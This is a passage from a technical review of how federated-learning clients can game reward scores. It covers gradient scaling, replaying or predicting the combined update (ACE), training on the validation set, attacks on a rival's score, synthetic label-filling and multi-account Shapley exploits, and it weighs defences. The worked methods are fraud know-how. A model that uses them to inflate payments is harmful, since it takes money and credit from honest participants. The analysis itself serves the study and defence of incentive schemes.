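- If the combined update is a weighted sum, a large enough c lifts the client's cosine to at least that of any rival. For example, if the first client sends (2, 0) and the second sends (0, 1), their cosines are 0.89 and 0.45. The second client draws level at c = 2.

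The second proposition shows that a suitable factor exists, but a client would have to guess it, because it depends on the other clients' updates, which the client can't see. Both proofs also treat the clients' weights as fixed and assume that the server averages the updates as they arrive.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) study scaling as a form of fraud in *Reward Fraud Attack and Defense for Federated Learning Based on Gradient Scale-up*. Their attack calculates a scaling factor for the client's update, and they report that it raised rewards significantly on MNIST and other datasets. They judge attacks and defences by a reward-cost ratio. If this is payment divided by cost, a client that spends 200 euros on training would raise its ratio from 2.5 to 3.75 by sending (0, 3) in the example above, since multiplying an update by three costs almost nothing. Their defence checks the length of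 each update to identify cheats, and it stopped the attack in their experiments.

A server can also scale every update to unit length before averaging. In the example, (0, 3) becomes (0, 1) again and both cosines return to 0.71. But length can carry information. A client whose data the model already fits well may send a short update that is mostly noise, and after normalisation it counts as much as everyone else's. Limits for length checks are also hard to set because honest updates differ in length, especially when the data are non-IID. A strict limit would reject some honest clients, while a loose one would allow moderate scaling.

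Some schemes make the problem worse by using the score as the client's weight in later rounds. Xu, Jiang and colleagues do this with a running average of past cosine scores in two methods, RFFL (from *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*) and GDR (from *Gradient-Driven Rewards*). Suppose the second client sends (0, 3) for a single round and the server sets the next round's weights in proportion to the cosines. The second client then has three times the first client's weight. If it goes back to sending (0, 1), the combined update still points mostly in its direction and it still scores 0.95. A running average would shrink this advantage but wouldn't remove it. GDR normalises the updates before comparing them, which prevents a client from gaining weight by sending a larger update, but a client that gains an early lead in some other way still gets more weight.

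The server could instead compare each client's update with the combined update of the other clients only. A client would then get no credit for agreeing with itself, and scaling its update would not change its own score. With three or more clients, however, a long update would still pull the reference for everyone else and could lower their scores, which would raise the sender's payment when the budget is fixed.

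### Sending back the last update

A client can also earn a high similarity score without training. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (2019) first considered clients that send random numbers, then introduced the delta weights attack, in which the client subtracts the previous global model from the current one and sends the difference. This difference is the combined update from the last round. Consecutive combined updates often point in similar directions, so the old update can have a high cosine similarity with the new one.

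Research on free riders has mostly studied clients that want the model for free. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (2022), for example, assumes that a free rider wants a good model and does not want to harm the server. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2020) proved that a client can get the model by returning the global model unchanged in every round. Under a cosine score, such a client would probably earn no money, because its update is zero and so has no direction. A client that sends back the last combined update could get both the model and the money.

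Free riding of this kind works best when few clients do it. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) points out that if most clients were free riders, the model would be unlikely to improve, which would defeat their purpose. A server can also easily spot clients that all send back the same old update, because their submissions are identical.

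Several defences look for signs of real training instead of agreement with the group:

- *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* uses how often each of a client's model weights changes.
- *FRIDA* (2024) uses privacy attacks, which infer facts about the data behind an update.
- *PASS* (2022) has clients test one another's updates on their own private data, after noting that cosine scores fail to recognise one type of free rider.

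### Predicting the next update

ACE replaces the old update with a better guess of the new one. The client starts from the last combined update and adds a correction for the distance the model has moved since:

predicted update = last combined update + H × (current model − previous model)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the model's parameters change. It is too large to compute in full, so the client estimates the product from a few saved copies of the global model. If the correction looks too large to trust, the client can use the last combined update instead. In one of the ACE experiments, Xu, Jiang and colleagues measured 0.004 seconds per round for the prediction and 1.10 seconds for honest training. Across all their tests, prediction was between 7 and 271 times faster than training.

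A good guess of the average update can score higher than an honest update, because the honest update differs from the average in ways that the guess does not. Suppose each of ten honest updates has a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 2, and all these parts are at right angles to one another. The individual part is a mixture of noise and whatever is special about that client's data. When all ten clients are honest, each update has a cosine of 0.53 with the average. If one client sends only the shared part, its cosine is 0.86, while the other nine have about 0.54, and its share of the payment rises from 10% to 15%. A client that sent exactly the average of the other clients' updates would have a cosine of 1 while adding nothing.

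To test the attack, Xu, Jiang and colleagues trained image classifiers with ten clients for 60 rounds on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They split the data equally, in unequal amounts, or so that some clients lacked some classes. The server used one of five scores, which were RFFL, GDR, FedSV, leave-one-out, and the accuracy of the client's own model. By default, the only attacker was the client that scored lowest when everyone was honest, and it sent its predictions without scaling them up.

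The table shows the attacker's share of the total score on CIFAR-10 for four of the five methods, including results from the longer version of the ACE paper. A share can be negative because FedSV and leave-one-out give negative scores to clients that seem to harm the model.

| Score | Equal data, honest | Equal data, ACE | Unequal amounts, honest | Unequal amounts, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine (RFFL) | 0.096 | 0.192 | 0.045 | 0.196 |
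| Own-model accuracy | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.086 | 0.106 |
| FedSV | 0.092 | 0.151 | −0.024 | 0.137 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.051 | 0.231 | −0.136 | 0.174 |

When clients had equal amounts of data, the attacker rose from last place to first under all four scores. With unequal amounts, it came first under RFFL and second under the others. A large rise in rank can bring little extra payment. Under own-model accuracy with equal amounts of data, the attacker gained nine places but only 6 euros from a budget of 1,000 euros, because all the clients' models were about equally accurate. Under RFFL with unequal amounts, its payment would rise from 45 to 196 euros.

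Scores that use a validation set also rose, because a prediction of the combined update indirectly contains what the other clients learned from their data. A model built from that prediction may do better on the server's test than one trained on the attacker's own poor data.

Scaling the prediction added little to the attack. In the RFFL test with equal data, the attacker's share was 0.192 without scaling and 0.207 when it multiplied its prediction by 2.5. In a further experiment, Xu, Jiang and colleagues had the attacker guess which of the five scores the server was using, and tried all 25 combinations of guessed and actual score. The attacker rose from last to first in 23 of them and to second in the other two. Normalising updates did not stop the attack, as the attacker came first every time the server used GDR, which normalises them.

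The attack increased the attacker's share by a larger factor when there were more clients. With 50 clients, the attacker's share under RFFL rose from 0.018 to 0.060 when clients had equal amounts of data, and from 0.007 to 0.064 when the amounts were unequal. This fits the explanation above, because averaging over more clients cancels more of the individual parts, so honest updates resemble the average less. In the worked example, a client that sends only the shared part scores 1.6 times as much as an honest client when there are ten clients, and 2.1 times as much when there are fifty.

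Choosing clients at random made the attack less effective, probably because the next combined update is harder to predict when it depends on who takes part. Under FedSV with equal data, the attacker's share rose from 0.083 to 0.116 when the server picked half of the clients each round, and from 0.092 to 0.151 when it used all of them. In the ACE experiments, GDR and RFFL needed every client in every round, so random selection couldn't protect them.

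The attack is hard to detect from the final model's accuracy. Across the 45 combinations of score, dataset and data split, the largest drop in accuracy compared with honest training was 1.4 percentage points. In many cases accuracy rose, by as much as 3.75 points, because the attacker's prediction replaced a poor update. Leaving that client out might also have raised accuracy, without the server having to pay the client. These results depend on the other clients still training. Xu, Jiang and colleagues tested groups of attackers making up as much as 30% of the clients, and the attackers' combined score still rose. But if every client predicted its update instead of training, there would be no new learning to predict.

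### Why filters missed the attack

Xu, Jiang and colleagues tested five filters against ACE on CIFAR-10, with random guessing as a sixth for comparison.

- **Multi-Krum** flags the updates that are farthest from the others in total.
- **Trimmed-Mean** flags the clients that most often send extreme values for individual parameters.
- **FABA** flags the update farthest from the mean.
- **Sniper** finds the largest group of updates that are all close to one another and flags the rest.
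- **FoolsGold** flags clients whose updates over time are too similar to each other.

Although the server knew how many attackers there were, no filter flagged the attacker's update in more than two of the sixty rounds (3.3%), and most flagged it in one or none. Random guessing would have flagged it in 10% of rounds.

The first four filters did worse than chance because they look for unusual updates, and a good prediction of the average is less unusual than an honest client's update. Any update they flag instead of the attacker's comes from an honest client, so the filters would add to the attack's damage if the server withheld payment from flagged clients.

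The FoolsGold result is less informative because FoolsGold is designed to detect several clients that behave alike, and this test had only one attacker. The filters did not include a length check like the one Yue and colleagues propose, but the default version of ACE does no scaling for such a check to detect.

### Scores that reward closeness

Similarity and distance scores both reward clients for agreeing with the group, so a client with rare data can lose money by being honest. Suppose two clients with common data both send (1, 0), and a third with rare data sends (0, 1). Their cosines with the average are 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45, so if payments are proportional to cosine, the third client gets 20% of the total. If it sends an update of the same length in the direction (2, 1), it gets 33%. This hurts the model because the rare component of the average falls from 0.33 to 0.15. The third client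 can do this without inventing anything, by playing down what makes its data different.

Experiments with honest clients suggest this penalty is real. In *Estimation of Individual Device Contributions for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2020), two clients held images of the digits 0 to 6, and a third held the only images of 7 to 9. Heuristics that ignored uniqueness scored the third client no higher than the others, although removing it would harm the model much more than removing one of the other two.

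Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared cosine scores with per-round Shapley values for nine clients with non-IID data. On four image datasets, the average rank correlation was between 0.002 and 0.211, so the cosine scores barely predicted the Shapley ranking. The low correlation may be partly due to their formula, which compares whole models. These all start from the same parameters, so the cosines may have been too close together to rank reliably.

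A client can raise a distance score with a simpler trick, which is to do very little and so stay close to the average. Scaling up its update doesn't help, because that usually moves its model away from the average. The table uses the earlier example of ten updates with a shared part of length 1 and individual parts of length 2, and shows the tenth client's share of the payment when the other nine are honest. The last column is for a score that rewards difference, calculated as 1 minus the cosine between the client's update and the average of the other clients' updates.

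| What the tenth client sends | Cosine | Inverse distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest update | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The shared part only | 15% | 26% | 3% |
| The model unchanged | No direction to score | 16% | No direction to score |
| An update of ordinary length at right angles to all the others | 4% | 8% | 15% |

When a client's score is the inverse of its distance from the combined update, a client that returns the model unchanged earns more than one that trains. A client that predicts the combined update can earn even more, and its score has no upper limit because its distance can approach zero. Capping the score would limit the payment but would not make training more profitable than doing nothing.

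Scores that compare a client's predictions with the global model's should have the same weakness, since a client that estimates the combined update well can build a model that gives similar predictions. No published experiment seems to test whether clients can game an inverse-distance or prediction-based score. Both similarity scores in the ACE tests were cosines, so the evidence against the other measures comes from calculations like these.

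### Scores that reward difference

A server could protect clients with rare data by rewarding difference instead. *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation* (2023) does something like this to set each client's weight. One part of its score rises as a client's update points away from the others, and is zero when they point the same way. The other part is the error that a model built from the other clients' parameters makes on this client's data. A high error suggests that the client has data the others lack.

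Both parts could also reward bad data. In a model with millions of parameters, a random update is almost always nearly at right angles to any other. The update at right angles in the table above could come from a hospital with a rare group of patients or from a random number generator, and a score based only on angles would give both 15%. The error measure could reward wrong labels, because a model trained by the other clients will also do badly on mislabeled data. There seems to be no published test of clients that fake novelty to raise such a score, so the possible gain in practice is unknown.

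Economic theory supports paying for diversity when the buyer can see the data it is getting. *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning* (Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2023) models participants such as national cancer registries, each of which cares most about its own population. It compares several ways to measure the information in the pooled data. Only the D-criterion, which uses the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, makes the participants' choices efficient for the group.

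In a simple case with two unrelated kinds of patient, the D-criterion is log(a) + log(b), where a and b are the numbers of records of each kind. With 90 common records and 10 rare ones, another rare record raises the score nearly nine times as much as another common one. This sensibly rewards clients for collecting rare cases, but it would also reward them for passing off common records as rare. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the organiser knows exactly what each participant contributed, which a federated server usually doesn't.

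*Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) proposes a score that needs no validation data and does not assume that a good update resembles the average. Such a score would not penalize clients for disagreeing with the group or reward them for guessing the average. The paper reports that the score correlates with how well clients' own models perform, but a server can't infer from a correlation among honest clients how the score would behave once clients choose their updates to raise it.

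## How can a client raise a validation or Shapley score?

Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values measure marginal utility, the change in the model's quality when a client's update is added to the others. To raise such a score, an update has to lower the loss on the server's validation data when it is added to at least some of the groups that the server tests. This is harder than making the update point in the same direction as the other clients' updates.

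Lengthening an update helps much less with a validation or Shapley score than with a cosine score. Suppose the loss is shaped like a bowl and a client's honest update would take the model exactly to the bottom. An update three times as long overshoots and raises the loss by three times as much as the honest one would have lowered it. Other crude methods also do badly. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, tested some of them against FedSV, the per-round Shapley value, with ten clients and the CIFAR-10 photographs. In one of their set-ups, a client that sent random noise stayed in last place, and a free rider rose only from tenth to eighth.

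A client can raise its score even when the server tests on its own data. The ACE attack raised FedSV and leave-one-out scores by predicting the group's next update. A client may also know the validation set or find labels that few other clients hold.

Small advantages matter because per-round scores add up. Suppose a model gains 60 points of accuracy over 100 rounds and ten honest clients get 6 points of credit each. A client that gains an extra 0.03 points per round finishes with 9. The server could not detect the extra 0.03 in any single round, because the sampling error of a validation set is usually much larger. Shapley values add up to the joint model's gain, so the 3 extra points come out of the other clients' credit unless the model improves.

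### Training on the validation set

A client that knows the validation set can raise its score by training on it. Suppose a joint model is right on 80% of the validation examples and 80% of new cases. One client adds the 1,000 validation examples to its training data, and accuracy rises to 90% on the validation set but only to 80.5% on new cases. The half-point is a real gain, because the extra labelled examples are useful. The other 9.5 points are overfitting, which means the model has learned those particular examples instead of the general pattern. A server that pays per point of validation accuracy would pay the client for all 10 points.

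*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) lists ways to exploit a market for training data. In one, a seller submits examples chosen to suit the buyer's validation set. Every example may be genuine, but the selection makes the seller's data look more useful than it is.

Clients can find out what is in the validation set in several ways. It may be a public benchmark, and Pejo and colleagues think clients usually know which benchmark decides their scores. Under secure aggregation, clients need the validation set to calculate their own leave-one-out scores. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest that each client could supply synthetic test data for the server to pool. In a consortium of ten, each member would then know about a tenth of the test set.

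Pejo and colleagues used this knowledge to build an attack called Self Improvement, in which the attacker searches directly for the update that maximises its own score. They tested it with five clients on Adult, a dataset of census records for predicting income. They scored the clients with leave-one-out and with GTG-Shapley, the faster approximation of the Shapley value.

The attacker needs the full validation set and must see the other clients' updates before the server combines them. Pejo and colleagues call this a hypothetical worst case. They suggest that the attacker might host the server in a federation that checks the scoring but not the training, or intercept the updates with a network provider's help.

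An attacker would struggle to get both the validation set and the other clients' updates. With secure aggregation, clients may have the validation set, but they can't see one another's updates. A client that calculates its own score could also report a false one, which is much easier. Without secure aggregation, the server has no need to share the validation set. The most plausible attacker is therefore a member that runs the server for everyone else. Whether the attack would work with a similar validation set, or with guesses of the other updates, is still an open question.

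The table shows how much the attacker's score rose when it repeated the attack across rounds.

| Clients' data | Score | Average rise | Average rise relative to the honest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID | Leave-one-out | 0.0037 | 2,120% |
| IID | GTG-Shapley | 0.0044 | 236% |
| Non-IID | Leave-one-out | 0.0078 | 3,862% |
| Non-IID | GTG-Shapley | 0.0198 | 39% |

The percentages are huge because the honest scores were close to zero. A rise of 0.0078 equals 3,862% only if the honest score was about 0.0002. The largest absolute rise in the table, 0.0198, is only 39% because the honest GTG-Shapley score was about 0.05.

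A client whose score starts near zero can still gain money from the attack, because payments depend on each client's share of the total. Suppose the five scores add up to 0.1 and the server divides 1,000 euros. A client that raises its score from 0.0002 to 0.008 would see its payment rise from 2 euros to about 74, still well below the 200 euros it would get from an equal split.

The score increases were statistically significant in every case except a single-round test of GTG-Shapley with non-IID data. However, because the attack had to process the whole validation set, Pejo and colleagues ran out of memory on anything larger than the Adult dataset, so there are no results showing how well it works on images.

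### Lowering a rival's score

A client's marginal utility depends on what the others send, so one client can lower another's score without altering the other's update. Pejo and colleagues call their version of this attack Targeted Decrease. The attacker looks for an update that minimises the rival's score while keeping the change in the joint model's loss that round within a set limit. The attacker again needs to see the other updates, but needs to know only 1% to 3% of the validation set. A consortium member that had supplied 10% of a pooled test set would know more than that.

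They tested this attack on Adult and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The table gives the average change in the victim's score when the attacker repeated the attack.

| Dataset | Clients' data | Leave-one-out | GTG-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | IID | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Adult | Non-IID | 0.258 | 0.053 |
| Fashion-MNIST | IID | 0.415 | 1.083 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Non-IID | 0.861 | 1.443 |

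On Adult with IID data, the attack had almost no effect, and most of the changes were not statistically significant. It worked better when the clients' data differed. Pejo and colleagues explain that it is hard to harm only one client when all of them hold similar data, and easier when the target's data is unusual. Honest clients with rare data are therefore more exposed to this attack too.

The relative changes are again hard to interpret. According to the heading of the paper's table, its percentages should apparently be multiplied by a further hundred, which would put one of them near 100,000%. Any fall of more than 100% turns a positive score negative, and the size of such a fall mostly depends on how close to zero the score started. Some of the absolute changes are also unstable, such as the 1.083 for Fashion-MNIST, which has a standard deviation of 1.244.

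The attack is a poor way to earn money, because in every case the attacker's own score fell by more than the victim's. Under GTG-Shapley, the scores of uninvolved clients often rose, so with a fixed budget those clients would collect what the attacker and victim lost. A company might still attack a competitor if a low score would get that competitor expelled from the consortium. It would have to act quickly, because repeating the attack over many rounds made the joint model's loss diverge, which an operator monitoring performance would notice.

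### Filling in missing labels

Pejo and colleagues describe an attacker who needs inside information, whereas Gao and colleagues' attacker exploits the credit a client earns under Shapley scoring for having data with labels that other clients lack.

A simplified example shows where this credit comes from. Suppose a model has to recognise ten equally common classes, and a group's utility is the percentage of classes its data cover. Clients X and Z hold classes 1 to 5, and Y holds classes 6 to 10. The Shapley value splits the ten points for each class equally among the clients holding it. Client Z then adds synthetic examples of classes 6 to 10 that are as good as real ones.

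| Client | Real classes | Honest Shapley value | After Z adds synthetic classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1–5 | 25 | 25 |
| Y | 6–10 | 50 | 25 |
| Z | 1–5 | 25 | 50 |

The joint model covers all ten classes in both cases, so it doesn't improve. Z's score doubles because the Shapley value also counts groups that exclude Y, where Z is now the only source of classes 6 to 10. Under leave-one-out scoring, Z would stay at zero, but Y's score would fall from 50 to zero because the joint model would now cover all ten classes without Y.

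In the experiments, ten clients each held about 3,000 images from only some of the classes. The attacker was the client with the lowest honest score. It used an image generator pretrained on the same kind of images to make a few examples of the classes it lacked. In each round, it adjusted these examples so that training on them would move the model in roughly the direction the model was already moving, then trained on them along with its real data.

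The attacker does not need the validation set. The paper is inconsistent about whether the attacker needs the other clients' updates. Under the stated assumptions, the attacker sees only the global models, but the algorithm as described uses the median of the honest updates as a guide. The attack would be much less practical if it required those updates.

The table shows the results under FedSV for three image-recognition networks. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. The attacker started in tenth place in every row. Its starting share was 0.055 in the first row and close to zero in the others.

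| Dataset | Network | Share after attack | Rank after attack | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.168 | 2 | 76.8% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 0.076 | 6 | 70.1% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.116 | 4 | 71.6% | 69.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.074 | 6 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | WRN-28-10 | 0.089 | 7 | 64.5% | 60.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | VGG16 | 0.107 | 5 | 73.2% | 69.6% |
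| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.093 | 6 | 84.1% | 81.2% |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 0.095 | 7 | 75.7% | 77.7% |
| SVHN | VGG16 | 0.126 | 6 | 83.5% | 81.1% |

In the first row, the attack would raise the attacker's payment from 55 to 168 euros out of a budget of 1,000 euros. In most of the other rows, it raised the attacker's share from zero to roughly the average, which is 0.100 for ten clients.

Some of this gain is probably an artefact of how Gao and colleagues chose the attacker. They picked the client with the lowest score, which would tend to score higher in a second run even if it stayed honest. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, the score of a client that trained on wrong labels rose from zero to 0.045, although the client cut the model's accuracy by nine points. But the synthetic-data attack earned a larger share than label flipping, random noise or free riding in all nine settings, so chance is unlikely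 to explain the whole gain.

The paper calculates shares by subtracting the lowest client's score from every client's score and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The client in last place should therefore always have a share of zero, but its share in the first row is 0.055. This discrepancy makes the threefold rise in that row less reliable than the move from tenth place to second.

A client's score can also change a lot when no one is cheating. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, compared eight aggregation rules in more than 20,000 training runs without attackers. In tests with three clients, switching the rule changed some clients' shares by as much as half of the total reward. That was an extreme case, but it is much larger than the attacker's gain of 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10. A jump that large in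 a client's share would therefore not be enough for an operator to conclude that the client had cheated.

Gao and colleagues repeated the attack with leave-one-out scores on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The attacker's share and rank rose again, while accuracy stayed about the same. In the simplified example above, Z's leave-one-out score was zero because Y already covered the missing classes perfectly. Real clients cover classes imperfectly, so extra examples can still improve the full group's model. The attacker's share can also rise just because the other clients' scores fall.

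Clients that already ranked high had less to gain. In one experiment, an attacker that started near the top kept roughly the same share or lost a little. In two other experiments, an attacker that started second moved up to first. A client near the top probably has fewer gaps in its labels to fill, and it can rise only a few places.

### What the synthetic data add

An attacker that made no synthetic data and only followed the group, by sending an update in the direction the model was already moving, rose from tenth place to seventh, with a share of 0.105. With synthetic data, it reached fourth, with a share of 0.163. Following the group therefore raises even a score based on testing the model, which fits the ACE results, but the synthetic examples raise it more.

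The other comparison used two attacks from *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024), which studies ordinary training where one party holds all the data. Its Shadow Attack, which uses knowledge of similar data to craft examples that look valuable, raised payments by at least 200%. Its Outlier Attack, which exploits scoring methods' tendency to rate unusual examples as influential, raised them by 185% to 643%. When Gao and colleagues adapted these attacks to federated learning, a client that started tenth rose only to sixth with one attack and eighth with the other. A client that started second fell to third with one and fifth with the other. Federated scores rate a whole update after local training, which seems to dilute the influence of a few special examples.

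Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the attack, from a quarter to four times the usual amount. The attacker's share rose with each increase, while accuracy stayed within a narrow range. If the extra synthetic data had raised the share by improving the model, accuracy should have risen too. The pattern looks more like Z's gain in the example, where credit moved from one client to another and the model stayed the same.

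The paper tested whether a server could catch the attacker with a filter that removes the updates farthest from the rest. Across three combinations of dataset and network, the filter removed the attacker's update in at most 2% of rounds, compared with 10% for picking a client at random. As with ACE, the attacker's update was less unusual than many honest ones, especially because honest clients held different classes. The paper tested no other defence, so the result is little evidence about defences that examine where a client's data came from.

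### Is it gaming if the model improves?

Pejo and colleagues are unsure whether to call Self Improvement an attack. They describe it as corrupting the fairness of the reward system, but also write that "it does deserve the elevated score", because the attacker's update improves the model on the measure everyone agreed to use.

There is a good case for paying such a client. Engineers often add synthetic examples to training data when some classes are rare, and if a hospital finds a generator that produces useful images of a rare condition, the other members get a better model. Refusing to pay because the images are synthetic would base rewards on the kind of data a client supplies rather than on how much it improves the model. In Gao and colleagues' second CIFAR-10 test, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 77.2%. If that gain is real, the attacker may have been worth more than the 76 euros it would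 receive from every 1,000 paid out.

The other clients still have reason to object. In the example with ten classes, Y loses half of its score although its data are as useful as before. If Y is a children's hospital and Z's synthetic patients imitate children, Y may decide that its smaller payment no longer covers its costs, and leave. The federation would then depend on Z's synthetic patients in place of Y's real ones. The operator may not notice the problem until Y leaves, because its total bill stays the same.

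*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes improvement from gaming when people change their behaviour to get a better result from a decision rule. For example, someone who applies for a programming job might contribute to open-source projects because the employer's software looks for such contributions. This is improvement if the work makes the applicant a better programmer, and gaming if it changes only the software's rating. To tell the two apart, the employer has to know what the applicant's ability would have been without the contributions.

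In federated learning, the test is whether the model is better than it would have been if the client had sent its honest update. By this standard, the same method can improve the model in one setting and game the score in another. In Gao and colleagues' nine tests, accuracy rose in three and fell in six, including a drop from 64.5% to 60.1% on Fashion-MNIST, and the average change across all nine was a fall of 0.7 points. The paper describes the attack as preserving accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with changes of four to seven points.

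The definition doesn't account for the size of the improvement, so the client that overfitted to the validation set would count as improving. If a server pays per point, it makes more sense to count that client's half-point improvement as a contribution and the rest of the increase in its score as gaming.

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) also allows for changes in behaviour that bring real improvement. Its model assumes that the observed relationship between people's features and their true quality still holds after they adapt. A server makes a similar assumption if it sees that honest clients with high scores have good data, and so pays any client whose score rises. A client can break that relationship by training on the validation set, which raises its score without improving its data.

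### A test on fresh data

Testing accuracy on fresh data that no client has seen, drawn from the population the model will serve, would settle much of the dispute. The server would train the model twice, once with the client's honest update and once with the update the client wants to be paid for, and compare the two models' accuracy on those data. An auditor could run this test in an experiment, or in a real federation if the client agreed to supply both updates.

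| Change in client's score | Change in validation accuracy | Change in fresh accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | +5 points | +5 points | A real contribution |
| Rises | +5 points | +0.5 points | Mostly overfitting |
| Rises | None | None | Credit taken from other clients |
| Rises | None | −4 points | Gaming that harms the model |

Neither paper establishes that the attacker's update improves the model. Pejo and colleagues' attacker optimised its update on the same data that determined its score, so a lower loss on those data can't show that the model would do better elsewhere. Gao and colleagues' attacker did not see the test images, so their accuracy figures are more informative, but they report only one figure per setting and don't measure variation between runs. Sampling error in the test set is too small to explain a seven-point rise, since the standard error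 is about half a point for 10,000 images at 70% accuracy. Differences between training runs might explain it, so the comparison needs several repeats.

Measuring smaller effects also requires a large test set. If two models disagree on 5% of examples, reducing the standard error of the difference in their accuracy to 0.25 percentage points takes about 8,000 fresh examples. Many hospitals would struggle to find that many labelled cases of a rare disease. Once the server has used those cases to set payments, clients can begin to learn about them from the results.

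Members can use fresh data to check whether the model improved, but they still have to agree on what a backup is worth. In the ten-class example, Z's synthetic data add nothing while Y takes part, but they would save 50 points if Y left. If there is a 10% chance that Y leaves, the backup is worth 5 points on average, but the Shapley value gives Z an extra 25.

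## How can a client profit from misreporting data or registering twice?

In the ten-class example, synthetic data earned credit as a backup for another client's data. A client can also create a backup of its own data by registering a second account with the same data. The Shapley formula treats that account as a separate client.

### Registering twice

In the example of clients A, B and C, A and B have overlapping data, so whichever of them joins first adds 20 points and the other adds 4. A joins before B in half of all orders, which gives A a Shapley value of ½ × 20 + ½ × 4 = 12.

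Suppose A registers a second account with the same data. Whichever of its accounts joins later adds nothing. But one of them now comes before B in two-thirds of all orders, so together they earn:

⅔ × 20 + ⅓ × 4 = 14.67

B comes first in only a third of the orders, so its score falls to ⅓ × 20 + ⅔ × 4 = 9.33. The joint model still gains 34 points. If the server divides 3,400 euros, A's payment rises by 267 euros, from 1,200 to 1,467, and B's falls by the same amount.

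| A's accounts | A's total score | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 14.67 | 9.33 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 18.55 | 5.45 | 10 |

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that extra accounts never lower their owner's total Shapley value if clients add less to larger groups and a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original. Each extra account adds less than the one before, and the total approaches what the owner's data could achieve alone, which is 20 points for A. Clients have the most to gain when their data are data that many others also have. C gains nothing from extra accounts because its data don't overlap with anyone else's.

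If B also opens a second account, A and B both go back to 12. Neither has gained, but either would lose by closing its extra account first. The server now has five accounts to score, which form 32 groups instead of 8.

The calculation assumes that the second account doesn't change the model. Under federated averaging it might, because A's data would get twice the weight, which could raise or lower accuracy.

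### Rules that resist copies

Under leave-one-out scoring, registering twice lowers a client's score. If the server removes one of A's accounts, the other still supplies the same data, so each account scores 34 − 34 = 0 and A loses the 4 points it had. But a client that obtained B's data could reduce B's score to 0 by registering an account with the same data.

The Banzhaf value averages a client's marginal gain over all groups of the other clients, weighting every group equally. A adds 20, 4, 20 and 4 points to the four possible groups, so it scores 12. If A registers twice, each account has eight possible groups to join, but half of them already contain the other account, and joining those adds nothing. Each account therefore scores 6, and the total is still 12. With three accounts the total falls to 9, and it approaches zero as A adds more accounts.

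Han and colleagues also propose a Robust Shapley value, which puts less weight on small groups. A client with common data adds most to small groups, and copying itself increases the weight of those groups. Under this rule, A scores 8.67 with one account and 8 with two.

Neither rule satisfies the efficiency axiom, so the scores need not add up to the joint model's gain. The Robust Shapley scores total only 25.67 of the 34 points when everyone is honest. A server with a fixed budget to divide can rescale the scores to use all of it, but in this example rescaling makes a second account profitable again.

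| Rule | A's points, one account | A's points, two accounts | A's share of budget, one account | A's share of budget, two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 12 | 14.67 | 35.3% | 43.1% |
| Banzhaf value | 12 | 12 | 35.3% | 40.0% |
| Robust Shapley value | 8.67 | 8 | 33.8% | 35.8% |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 0 | 22.2% | 0% |

A's share rises under the Banzhaf value because B's score drops from 12 to 8 while A's stays the same. The paper's proofs concern points, so they protect a server that pays a fixed price per point and keeps whatever is left over, but not one that shares out a fixed sum.

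Han and colleagues show that a client gains little by altering its copies slightly, for instance by adding noise, if the altered copies are still nearly redundant. If a copy adds at most ε to the value of any group that already has another copy, altering k + 1 accounts raises their total score by at most (k + 1)ε. A server that uses one of the robust rules therefore doesn't have to recognise copies.

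Another solution is to charge for each account. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) describes a market whose members all want a model. Each account submits a validation task along with its training data and pays according to how much the joint model improves on its own model. The market divides this money among the accounts using a version of the Shapley value.

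In the example, the scheme charges A 14 points' worth of money (34 − 20) and pays it 15.5, leaving a profit of 1.5. With two accounts, A pays 28 and gets back 22.4, so it loses 5.6. The proof that copying is never profitable assumes that copied data don't change the model, that extra data never hurt, and that each client's data are worth more when others have contributed more. The example doesn't meet the last assumption because its returns diminish, but Ohrimenko and colleagues note that the result can hold without it. A fee like this could suit hospitals that will use the model themselves, but not a network that pays anonymous machine owners to train a model for someone else, because they would have no reason to pay for an improvement they don't need.

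### Splitting a dataset between accounts

A client can also profit by splitting its data among extra accounts, without copying any of it. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack, because a firm could do it through subsidiaries.

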